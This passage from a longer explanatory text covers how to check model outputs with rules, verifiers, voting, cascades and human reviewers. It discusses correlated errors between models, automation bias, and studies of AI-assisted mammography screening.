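A rule or plausibility test checks a result against conditions it must meet. For example, the items on an invoice must add up to the total, and a date of birth can't be in the future. Rules catch only the errors their authors anticipated, but they cost almost nothing to run, so an organisation can apply them to every result, including those above the threshold. In the running example, suppose a rule flags 105 of the 8,500 accepted results, including 20 of the 59 wrong ones and 85 correct ones. The reviewer from the last section, who costs 4 per case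 and errs on 5% of cases, then checks all 105. Errors among the 8,500 fall from 59 to about 44, and the day's cost falls by about 1,050.

A verifier tests the answer itself, which can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Software can also look up a reference in a database or run a program on test cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provisions or did not exist. A lookup in a complete database would catch provisions that don't exist, but not real ones that are wrong for the question.

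Testing a program has a similar limit. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of passing 200 random tests. And if the same language model writes both the program and its tests, one misreading of the task can affect both.

### Voting, cascades and vetoes

In parallel voting, every component processes every case and the system uses the majority answer. This takes at least three components, so that there can still be a majority when two disagree. If three models each had an accuracy of 76.8% on the 1,500 referred cases and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on about 205 cases, compared with 348 for one model.

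The voting rule affects which kind of error remains. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining object-detection systems. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any system detects, the consensus rule keeps those that at least half of the systems detect, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all of them detect. The affirmative rule misses the fewest real objects, such as pedestrians, but it also keeps the most false detections, such as shadows that make a car brake.

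A cascade runs components one after another, starting with the cheapest. Each case stops at the first component whose confidence score reaches that component's threshold. If a small model costs 1 unit per case and a large model costs 50, running the large model on all 10,000 cases costs 500,000 units. Running the small model on every case and the large model only on the 1,500 that fall below the small model's threshold costs 85,000 units.

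The third arrangement pairs the main model with a simpler component that can only withhold a result. Engineers already use such "safety wrappers" in railways and aircraft. The simpler component cannot introduce a wrong answer of its own, and it may be small enough for engineers to test far more thoroughly than a neural network. Zoppi and colleagues measure its value with two ratios:

error drop = withheld errors / all errors of the main model

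useful share = withheld errors / all withheld results

For the invented rule above, applied to the 8,500 accepted results, the error drop is 20/59 (34%) and the useful share is 20/105 (19%). Vetoed cases still need a person, another component or a fallback.

### When the components disagree

If two components give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Some systems can respond safely without that information. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs ran on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned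 the signals red.

When the system has to produce an answer, the right response depends on the checker. A calculation or a database lookup can usually overrule a model if its input is correct. If the model misread a digit, a sum based on that digit will be wrong too.

An organisation with two models can use records of their earlier disagreements to estimate which one is right. Suppose the first model classified a payment as fraudulent, the second classified it as genuine, and the second was right in 95 of the last 100 such cases. The probability that "genuine" is wrong is then about 5%. That is below the 9% at which a review became worthwhile in the last section, so the organisation can accept the answer. If each model was right in about half of such cases, the records don't help to choose between the two answers, and the case has to go to a person or a fallback.

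### How shared errors weaken a check

A disagreement is at least visible. Two components that make the same mistake agree with each other, and the wrong result looks confirmed.

Suppose a second model checks the 1,500 referred cases in the running example and, like the first model, is wrong on 348 of them. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 23.2% of the cases the first got wrong, the same rate as on the other cases. The second column of figures shows the results if the second model instead repeats 60% of the first model's errors.

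| | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 885 | 1,013 |
| Both wrong | 81 | 209 |
| Disagreement | 534 | 278 |
| Cases in agreement | 966 | 1,222 |
| Error rate when they agree | 8.4% | 17.1% |

When the two models share errors, they agree more often but the results are worse. They agree on 81% of the cases instead of 64%, so anyone who picked the checker that confirmed the first model most often would pick the worse one.

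Suppose the organisation accepts every answer on which the models agree and sends the disagreements to the reviewer. If the models' errors are independent, 108 wrong results remain and the cost is about 12,900, excluding the cost of running the second model. Sending all 1,500 cases to the reviewer leaves 75 errors and costs 13,500, so the second model saves a little money but leaves more errors. If 60% of errors are repeated, 223 errors remain and the cost rises to about 23,400.

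The difference comes from the 9% limit. When independent models agree, the error probability falls to 8.4%, just low enough to skip the review. When the models share errors, it is still 17.1% after they agree, so those cases need a reviewer anyway and the second model saves nothing. At these prices, the second model pays for itself only if it repeats less than about 25% of the first model's errors, and even a fully independent model would repeat 23% of them.

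A checker that works differently can do far better. Suppose a database lookup confirms only 5% of the model's errors and wrongly contradicts 10% of its correct answers. It then sends 446 cases to the reviewer, about 40 errors remain, and the cost is about 5,750. The lookup doesn't have to supply an answer, because the reviewer does that.

In tasks with many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which exposes the error. This helps less when the models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

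### Programs written by separate teams

Long before language models, software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write several programs from one specification and a vote among the programs decides each output. If each of three programs failed independently on one input in 1,000, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked without discussing the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99%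 of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Some students had to test whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and more than one remembered 0° but forgot 180°. The specification did not cause this, and the same faults appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several common faults.

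Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claims less than its reputation suggests. It limits the result to one small program and says the technique may still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

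Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is large enough to contain them. Programs written by different agents and in different languages made this mistake, so changing the language did not prevent it.

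Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the technique, because voting helped. Across all 17,296 groups of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs was 131, compared with 387 for single programs. Part of this gain came from one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173. No failures occurred in 56% of single programs and 68% of groups. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group had made, but it had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared.

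*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial gain on a wider range of tasks. The study used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved without any failed test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and it fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt's wording.

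### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

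Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute to this, because they would make good models appear wrong on the same questions. But a user still can't count on two excellent models to check each other well.

In the October 2026 study of Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of 305 four-option questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

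Giving the weaker models as many votes as the stronger ones does not by itself explain the poor result. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. The vote was still better than a typical single model. An organisation that can't tell which model is best for its task might therefore gain from voting, but one that can measure this should start with the best model.

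Shared errors also matter when one language model judges another model's output. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers by comparing them with their own answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether models with different designs make different errors. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, whereas language models can reason in text before they answer. The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. All five judged the same essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, on nine datasets with human judgments.

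The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident wrong judgments on the seven sets that used graded scales. The language models repeated 96.0% of these errors for Jev and 86.5% for the Decider. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to comparable items.

Some of these "errors" may be legitimate differences of opinion. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that the raters disagreed about. But across all of Jev's errors, the language models also repeated them more often than expected, and the excess was greatest where Jev was most confident. In the running example, a second model is therefore least likely to catch the 59 wrong results above the threshold.

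### What cascades can achieve

A cascade is more accurate than its larger model alone only if the larger model would add more errors than it would correct among the results accepted from the smaller model. In the running example, suppose the larger model would correct 40 of the 59 accepted errors but make 10 new ones among the other accepted results. Running the larger model on everything would then produce 30 fewer errors than the cascade.

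Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades with a decision model first and one of the inexpensive language models second. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure the result. The second stage often had little to add to the Decider, because the Decider was already the best single judge or tied for first on six of the nine sets. Letting several judges vote worked no better.

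The savings were much larger. In the main comparison, the language models cost 29 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Cascades that matched the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven of the nine sets when Jev ran first, and on six when the Decider ran first.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) designed a cascade of language models to pick which of two texts most human raters would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges first. Cases where its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5, and those where GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict.

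The system computes its confidence score by having the model imitate five human raters. Each prompt contains five examples of how one rater judged other texts, and the system averages the model's probabilities over the five prompts. On a set of summaries, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039.

To set the thresholds, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with human verdicts on labelled cases. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv, they calculated an upper bound on the error rate, but they searched in a fixed order. They started with a very strict threshold, lowered it step by step and stopped before the bound exceeded the permitted rate. Because the order is fixed and the search ends at the first failure, each step can use the whole permitted chance of error instead of a fraction of it.

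The test on summaries used 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement, with a 10% chance of missing that target allowed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the cascade met the target 90.8% of the time and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 with a plain threshold of 0.9 on its score gave a verdict on 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of the divisions. In a test on chatbot conversations, the cascade exceeded 80% agreement on the 79.1% of cases it decided, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those.

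This success is compatible with the small gains that Rao and Callison-Burch found, because their cascades had to decide every case. The cascade built by Jung and colleagues reached its target by leaving the hardest cases undecided. In the test on summaries, it left 44% undecided, and a person would still need to judge those. The guarantee also concerns agreement with most human raters, so it does not cover the raters' own mistakes.

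### Measuring shared errors before relying on a checker

An organisation can measure shared errors by running both components on labelled cases and counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. The labels must come from a source that neither component influenced. Most of the cases should be ones the system would refer, because a checker that does well on easy cases may do badly on uncertain ones.

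Nogueira and colleagues give a formula for the overlap to expect by chance. If the first component fails on F₁ of T cases and the second on F₂, independent failures would coincide on

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

cases on average. In the running example, E is 348 × 348 / 1,500, or 81. To judge whether a larger overlap could be luck, they divide the excess by its standard deviation:

z = (observed overlap − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

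With 209 shared errors, √V is 6.9 and z is about 18.6, far larger than chance would explain, so the two components tend to fail on the same cases. With enough test cases, however, even a harmless overlap gives a large z. The decision to accept agreed results should therefore depend on the error rate when the two components agree.

Part of the overlap may come from cases that are hard for any model. Suppose half of the 1,500 cases are hard, with an error rate of 40%, and half are easy, with a rate of 6.4%. Two models with these rates would each make 348 errors. Even if they erred independently within each half, they would both be wrong on about 123 cases, compared with 81 if their errors were independent across all the cases. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The cause of the overlap affects which other checker is worth trying,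 but not whether the organisation can trust agreement.

The same counts give an upper limit on what any voting rule could achieve, which is the share of objects that at least one component gets right. Nagao and Machida calculate this share and the share that all components get right. In an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog, if both systems detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog, these shares are two thirds and one third. In the running example, the upper limit is 95% if the models' errors are independent and 86% if the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors. Designers can compare candidate pairs this way before choosing a voting rule.

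Estimating how often the checker repeats the first model's errors requires a large enough sample of those errors. If the checker repeats 60 out of 100, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. In the running example, finding 100 errors takes about 430 labelled cases among those referred, but about 14,400 among those accepted. For systems on which lives depend, the required failure rates can be so low that no practical test is long enough to confirm them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in such systems.

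It also helps to find out what the components have in common before testing them. The Decider's released training code labels artificial examples with a model from the same family as one of the language-model judges. Rao and Callison-Burch mention this as one possible source of shared errors. A checker that learned from the first model's answers may have learned its mistakes too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so upgrading either component can weaken the check even as both become more accurate. The organisation therefore has to repeat the measurement after each upgrade.

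## Sending doubtful cases to a person

In the running example, the reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases, regardless of the model's answer. This holds only if the reviewer judges each case independently. A reviewer who sees the model's answer may adopt it and so repeat the model's errors, much as a second model trained on the same data would. How often this happens depends largely on how the review is designed.

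### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed each image with a grade that they attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

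In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Ordinary screening software would rarely be wrong that often, but results below a confidence threshold are wrong much more often than the rest. In the running example, 23% of the referred results are wrong, which is close to the experiment's rate.

Doctors who use language models are also prone to automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and the other received advice without those errors. The doctors given the faulty advice averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

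In the running example, a reviewer who doesn't see the model's answers makes 75 mistakes on the 1,500 referred cases: 17 on the 348 that the model got wrong and 58 on the 1,152 that it got right. Showing the answers could at best prevent the 58 mistakes on cases the model got right. Even then, the reviewer would make more mistakes than without the answers if automation bias led them to confirm more than 75 of the model's 348 errors, or about 22%.

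On the 8,500 results above the threshold, a reviewer would make fewer mistakes by always following the model (59) than by working without it (425). This may help explain a result in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, which simulated several ways of adding AI to breast screening. Automation bias made the results worse where several people read each image but better where only one did. A lone reader can make fewer mistakes by copying a more accurate model, but a second reader who copies it no longer provides an independent check.

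One solution is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has given one. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a workflow in which radiologists read both the doubtful images and those the model confidently classifies as cancer, with no indication of the model's classification. If a radiologist gives an image from the second group a BI-RADS grade below 3, the software displays a warning and the radiologist can look again.

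A British trial called EDITH should provide direct evidence on the order in which AI and specialists should read mammograms. It began recruiting in November 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women over about three years. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, AI will grade one group's mammograms before specialists review them and will examine another group's after specialists have assessed them.

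### The evidence and the reason for doubt

More information about the case can help a reviewer more than the model's prediction does. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. On average, the history improved their assessments but the probabilities did not. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident but made assessments worse when it was uncertain, and uncertain cases are the ones sent to a person when referral is based on a confidence threshold.

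The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own judgement, and wrongly treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a disease is present in half of all patients, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate a probability of 80% for this one, which is odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both estimates were based on the same shadow on the image, the probability would still be about 80%.

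The reason for doubt is most useful when it shows the reviewer where to look, so "the third digit is unclear" is more helpful than "confidence 0.62". Listing the model's leading candidates makes the question more specific, as when the robot of Ren and colleagues asked which of two bowls to use. But the list also reveals which answers the model ranked highest and may omit the right one, so the reviewer needs a way to enter another answer.

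Some researchers want to show readers how reliable the AI's reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that such a system found 93% of the cancers (its sensitivity). Its negative predictive value was 94.6%, so 5.4% of the women with a negative result had cancer. Fewer than 1% of women in ordinary screening have cancer, so the test must have included an unusually high share of cancers. Neither figure measures whether readers became better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions.

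### A finding or only a yes

A reviewer can answer "Is this correct?" without looking at the case. Most of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done this when they approved a clearly dangerous command. If the reviewer in the running example confirmed everything, all 407 of the model's errors would remain and the organisation would pay 6,000 a day for the reviews.

Careless review is harder when reviewers must enter their own answer instead of approving the model's. For example, a clerk can type the amount on an invoice without seeing the model's reading, and software can compare the two. With thousands of possible amounts, a careless entry is unlikely to match, and the comparison also exposes typing errors. When a reviewer classifies an image and has only two possible answers, a guess matches half the time, so the organisation might also ask the reviewer to mark the part of the image that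 supports the answer.

Recording findings takes longer than clicking an answer, and the extra effort is easiest to justify where a wrong confirmation has serious consequences. A graded answer is a compromise between the two. The BI-RADS grade takes little time to enter but gives the software more information than "recall" or "don't recall", and Leibig and colleagues use it to decide when to show their warning.

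### Settling disagreements

A reviewer who doesn't see the model's answer will disagree with it on about 389 of the 1,500 referred cases. The reviewer is right in 331 of these, or 85%, so the human answer should normally stand. But this percentage varies with the model's confidence, so confidence helps to show where a second opinion is worthwhile.

| Model's confidence score | Disagreements | Reviewer wrong | Errors avoided by a second reviewer | Value of avoided errors | Cost of second review |
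|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 142 | 40 | 32 | 3,200 | 570 |
| below 0.80 | 246 | 18 | 6 | 600 | 980 |

The table assumes that the second reviewer costs 4 per case, makes the final decision and is also wrong on 5% of cases. Under these assumptions, a second opinion is worth the cost only in the upper band. People tend to find the same cases hard, so 5% is probably too low for disputed ones. But in the upper band, the second reviewer could be wrong on more than 20% of cases and still be worth the cost.

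Many breast screening programmes already have a procedure for doubtful cases. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* applied the idea to photographs of the retina. AI replaced one of the two readers, and arbitration settled disagreements. This substantially reduced human reading while keeping diagnostic performance comparable in selected settings.

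Whoever settles a disagreement needs to judge the case itself rather than just choose between the two answers. Showing both answers without saying which came from the model may help prevent automation bias at this stage too.

### Time for each case

If each review takes two minutes, 1,500 reviews a day take 50 hours, or about eight people reviewing for six hours each. Cutting the time to one minute might save 3,000 a day. But if it raised the reviewers' error rate from 5% to 8%, the 45 extra mistakes a day would cost 4,500.

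Referred cases are also likely to take longer than average, because the threshold removes the easy ones. Suppose a model handles 38% of cases, which would each have taken a person 40 seconds, and the remaining 62% take 60 seconds each. The number of cases people review falls by 38%, but their reviewing time falls by only 29%. An organisation that bases staffing on the share of cases referred will therefore have too few reviewers. A fixed hourly quota adds to the problem, because reviewers may make up for a hard case by rushing the next one.

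### Mixing in known cases

An organisation can get a first indication of how attentive a reviewer is by measuring how often they change the model's answer. In the running example, a careful reviewer changes about 26% of the 1,500 referred results. A reviewer who confirms 97% of them changes only 45, so at least 303 of the 348 errors remain.

The organisation can't tell good changes from bad ones using this figure alone. To do that, it can mix cases into the reviewer's work whose correct answers it already knows from a later outcome or an expert panel. Some should contain errors the model actually made, because artificial mistakes may be easier to spot. Others should be correct, to measure how often the reviewer changes a right answer. The cases must look like ordinary work, and software must remove them afterwards so that nobody makes a payment or calls a patient because of them.

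If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. At five planted errors a day, collecting 100 results takes 20 working days, so this method can detect a lasting decline in attention but not a lapse lasting one afternoon. Pooling results from several reviewers gives a faster estimate of the catch rate for the whole workflow.

The test is especially useful where real errors or positive cases are rare. The German radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, so their ordinary results provide little evidence of how many cancers each one would miss.

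### The Dutch mammography study

Some of the most detailed evidence on dividing cases between a model and people also comes from breast screening. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, applied the approach to 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. Two radiologists had read each examination between 2003 and 2018. The records contained 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result.

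In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, software located suspicious regions, a neural network rated each one, and the software combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of cancer. It also calculated an uncertainty, and if this was above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination. Otherwise, the cancer score alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests.

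The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region. As with a language model's answers, higher entropy means more doubt. It is 1 bit when the probability is 0.5, 0.98 bits at 0.42 and 0.56 bits at 0.13. Radiologists therefore receive the cases with probabilities in the middle of the range, and the model handles those at both ends, as with the two thresholds for fraudulent payments in an earlier section. Simple measures like this did at least as well as more demanding ones.

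The team divided the women into two equal groups. They used one group to choose the thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then tested these thresholds on the other group.

| Who reads the examinations | Share read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
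| Two radiologists | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Model alone | 0% | 52.8 | about the same |
| Radiologists for the highest cancer scores | 91.1% | about the same | about the same |
| Radiologists for uncertain results | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |

The model decided 38.1% of the examinations alone. Published accounts differ slightly on the rates. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study, gives both 23.6 and 23.7 recalls per 1,000 for the hybrid strategy. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* puts cancer detection at 6.6 for both strategies, but prints the rates as percentages, which makes them ten times too high. Apart from that error, the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the hybrid's cancer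 detection runs from 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000.

The uncertainty measure separated reliable results from unreliable ones. The area under the curve, the chance that an examination with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.96 when the model was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Radiologists found more cancers than the model in the uncertain group, but Allegretto quotes Verboom in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* as saying that they also made more mistakes when the model was uncertain. Referral can help even if these cases are also hard for the reviewer, provided that they are harder for the model.

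In the certain group, the model found 85.4% of the cancers and the radiologists 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained fewer than 80 cancers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points. The hybrid strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The first radiologist had also graded that examination normal, and the woman was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed and arbitration followed.

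The study was retrospective, so it could not show how radiologists would behave once most of the easy examinations were removed. It did not measure reading time, and all the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, which would still go to the usual two readers, so a programme with many such women would save less work. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably wouldn't apply directly to countries like the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

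Under the hybrid strategy, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations. According to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, the researchers suggest that the model could decide alone only when it is certain that the risk is low. Sending its recalls to radiologists as well would mean that a person confirms every recall, and would raise the share of examinations radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. But the radiologists might also reject some correct recalls. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the team plans a prospective study of 84,000 women.

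### Why clearing normal cases is not enough

A model that clears only the lowest-risk examinations, as in the third row of the table, can miss cancers that radiologists would have found but can't find any they would have missed. To keep detection at its previous level, it has to clear very few examinations, which limits the work it saves. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early test of this approach, found that clearing 47% of examinations would exclude 7% of those with cancer, while clearing 17% would exclude 1%.

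Leibig and colleagues used warnings to make up for such losses. They developed and tested a model with two thresholds on 1.2 million German mammography studies. Their main test covered 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They compared the combined system with a single radiologist, before any consensus conference. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears.

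| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model for confident results, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The model was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but it improved the combined result while correctly clearing 63% of examinations. In 10,000 women with 60 cancers, the combination would find one or two more cancers and raise about 100 fewer false alarms.

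The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning and every report the model had filled in as normal. The researchers point out that radiologists could improve the result by correcting wrong suggestions or worsen it by dismissing correct warnings. In practice, warnings would appear only after the radiologist had decided that the image was not suspicious. The test also left out interval cancers. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

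### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that sends each case to either the model or a clinician, depending on which is more likely to be right. This approach is called learning to defer, and CoDoC applies it to commercial models that a hospital can't alter. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

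When the model would report cancer, asking a clinician changes the result only if the clinician disagrees. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. For a score near z, referral is better if

(1 − λ) × h(z) > λ × k(z)

Here h(z) is the share of all healthy women who have a score near z and whom the clinician would clear, and k(z) is the same share among women with cancer. With equal weights, referral to the clinician is better if h is 3% and k is 1%, because it would avoid false alarms for 3% of healthy women and lose 1% of cancers. When the model would clear the woman, a similar comparison uses the cases in which the clinician would report cancer.

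When the records contain few cancers, many pairs of thresholds may look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths the shares across neighbouring scores so that one unusual case can't determine the rule. The 12,169 British cases the researchers used to fit CoDoC included 243 cancers.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms of 25,856 other British women. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. With one setting, CoDoC reached 68.3% and 96.9%, so it produced eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, which means ten more false alarms per 1,000 than double reading. The researchers call this specificity "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. They estimate that the system would save about 1.4 human readings per case.

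Like the Dutch and German studies, this study combined new model outputs with old human decisions. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, described the medical setting as hypothetical. The human benchmark was also not fully independent, because the second British reader could see the first reader's opinion.

### Routing by risk in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different rule with real patients. An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

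Choosing which cases to send to radiologists by risk leads to different decisions than choosing them by uncertainty. If a model gives a 98% probability of cancer, its uncertainty is low, so the Dutch system would recall the woman without a radiologist reading the image, while a system based on risk would assign two radiologists. At 2%, the Dutch system would clear her, but in MASAI one radiologist would still read the image. The two rules agree only on intermediate cases with enough risk to need two readers.

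Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University says AI support reduced reading work by 44%.

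The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It also can't show how much of the higher sensitivity came from assigning a second reader by risk and how much came from the marks on the images.

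### When combining people and models helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something. It also did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

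When a person reviews a model's advice, rejecting good advice can reduce accuracy as much as accepting bad advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it.

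In the successful mammography simulations, a rule determines who handles each case before anyone reads it. The radiologist doesn't have to work out how far to trust the model, and the model decides only where past data show that it performs well. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiment that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's probabilities properly.

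However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the experiments in which people misused advice observed their actual behaviour, whereas the simulations assumed that radiologists would read the referred images as they had before. MASAI avoids this problem, but a radiologist saw every mammogram, so it doesn't show that a model can safely decide confident cases alone. Its result also suggests that showing people AI output can work when it points to something they can examine for themselves.

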